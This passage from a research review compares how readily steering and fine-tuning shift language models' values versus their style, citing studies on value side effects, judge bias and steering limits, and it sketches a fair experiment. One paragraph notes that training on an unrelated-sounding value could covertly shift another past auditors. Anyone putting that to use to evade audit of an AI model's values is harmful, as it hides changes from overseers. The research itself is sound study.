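Most of these tests treat each value separately, but values may be linked within a model. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained four Olmo 3 and Qwen 3 models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on one value at a time and measured the effect on 66 values. The values came from Anthropic's document describing how its Claude models should behave. One was to avoid even white lies that make people feel good.

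To score the models, they wrote 11,188 scenarios in which two values called for different actions. Let *a* be a model's average score for following a value before training, and *a*′ its score afterwards, both from 0 to 1. The effect is

(*a*′ − *a*) / (1 − *a*) if the score rises, and (*a*′ − *a*) / *a* if it falls.

Each shift is therefore expressed as a fraction of the largest shift possible in that direction. A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 gives 0.5 because it covers half the distance to 1. A fall from 0.6 to 0.45 gives −0.25 because it covers a quarter of the distance to 0.

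Liu and colleagues then tried to predict these effects before training. The similarity between two values' written descriptions barely predicted how training on one would affect the other, with a correlation of 0.05. The similarity between their steering vectors was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.45. The highest possible correlation was about 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions, while training on honesty may affect kindness more than training on kindness affects honesty.

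A correlation of 0.45 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation, so most side effects would still surprise a developer. But the descriptions' failure to predict side effects matters for covert steering, because someone could shift one value by training on another that sounds unrelated. An auditor who read only the stated aims of the training would have little chance of predicting the shift.

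The similarities between values were much the same in all the models, with an average correlation of 0.84. This suggests that models organise values in a similar way, although these models came from only two families.

Whether a trained value lasts also seems to depend on the values trained with it. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen 3 8B on 64 sets of six values, then inserted into the conversation a reply that contradicted those values. Models trained on sets whose values had similar steering vectors kept to their values more often (correlation 0.43). If robustness depends partly on the combination, a fixed ranking of values from fragile to robust would be misleading.

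### The missing comparison between style and values

None of these studies steers both style and values in the same model with the same intervention and scores them on the same scale. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. It tested six models as judges of other models' answers. Each judge received a profile of a user's values and preferred style, then chose which of two answers the user would prefer. The answers' values and style varied independently. For example, one answer might support immigration in a warm tone and the other oppose it in a cold one.

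When one answer matched the preferred values and the other matched the preferred style, the judges tended to choose the one that matched the style. This could affect training, since developers use such judges to score answers. But the judges were choosing between two finished answers, so the experiment doesn't measure how far a model's own answers move. Ghate and colleagues kept only conversations in which GPT-4.1 could pick the right answer when given only the relevant preferences, so both differences were detectable. The style difference may still have been easier to notice, because the answers expressed their values only implicitly.

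Other studies suggest that "style" is too varied to compare with "values" as a single group. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* steered two models towards a range of stylistic traits. Bullet points, formal tone and rhetorical questions were among the ten easiest in both models, while rhyme, screenplay format and tweet style were among the ten hardest. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) found that steering small models towards low-level features such as emoji and punctuation succeeded substantially less often than steering them towards more abstract concepts. Such low-level features should have been the easiest to steer if style were simply a shallow layer.

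A fair experiment would start with questions whose answers can vary in both style and values. An answer to "Should I move home to look after my father?", for example, can be long or short, warm or cool, and can favour family tradition or independence. Researchers would choose perhaps 20 stylistic traits and 20 values and try to both increase and decrease each one, because a model that is already warm has little room to become warmer.

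Researchers would also have to match the interventions. Every target would get a prompt of the same form, a steering vector of the same relative strength, and the same number of training pairs with equally clear contrasts. They would compare shifts only at settings where the answers stayed equally relevant and coherent.

The hardest part is the common scale, since nobody can directly compare 40 extra words with a stronger preference for tradition. One solution is to collect people's answers to the same questions and use their natural variation as the unit:

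standardised shift = average change in the model's answers / standard deviation of people's answers

If the length of people's answers has a standard deviation of 80 words, then 40 extra words is a shift of 0.5 standard deviations. A 1-point change in their scores for tradition is a shift of the same size if those scores have a standard deviation of 2 points.

The scorer would also need care. When Kim and colleagues had several models rate how strongly the same texts supported or opposed a value, the models disagreed 48% of the time even on whether a text was for or against it. Ranking texts against each other reduced this to 29%, so comparing pairs of answers would be more reliable than asking for a score, though still not very reliable.

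A shift would count as a change in values only if it appeared on subjects the intervention didn't mention. The researchers would therefore repeat the questions in new situations, at different lengths and after further ordinary fine-tuning. They would also show each reader a single answer and ask whether anything seemed wrong with it.

If values are a thin surface, they should shift as far as style does and be just as easy to overwrite. If they form a stable core, style should shift while values mostly return to where they started. If the answer differs by value, steerability should vary more among values and among stylistic traits than it does between the two groups. For example, it might range from 0.2 to 0.9 for stylistic traits, with an average of 0.55, and from 0.1 to 0.8 for values, with an average of 0.45. Whether a behaviour was a value would then be a poor predictor of how easy it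 was to steer.
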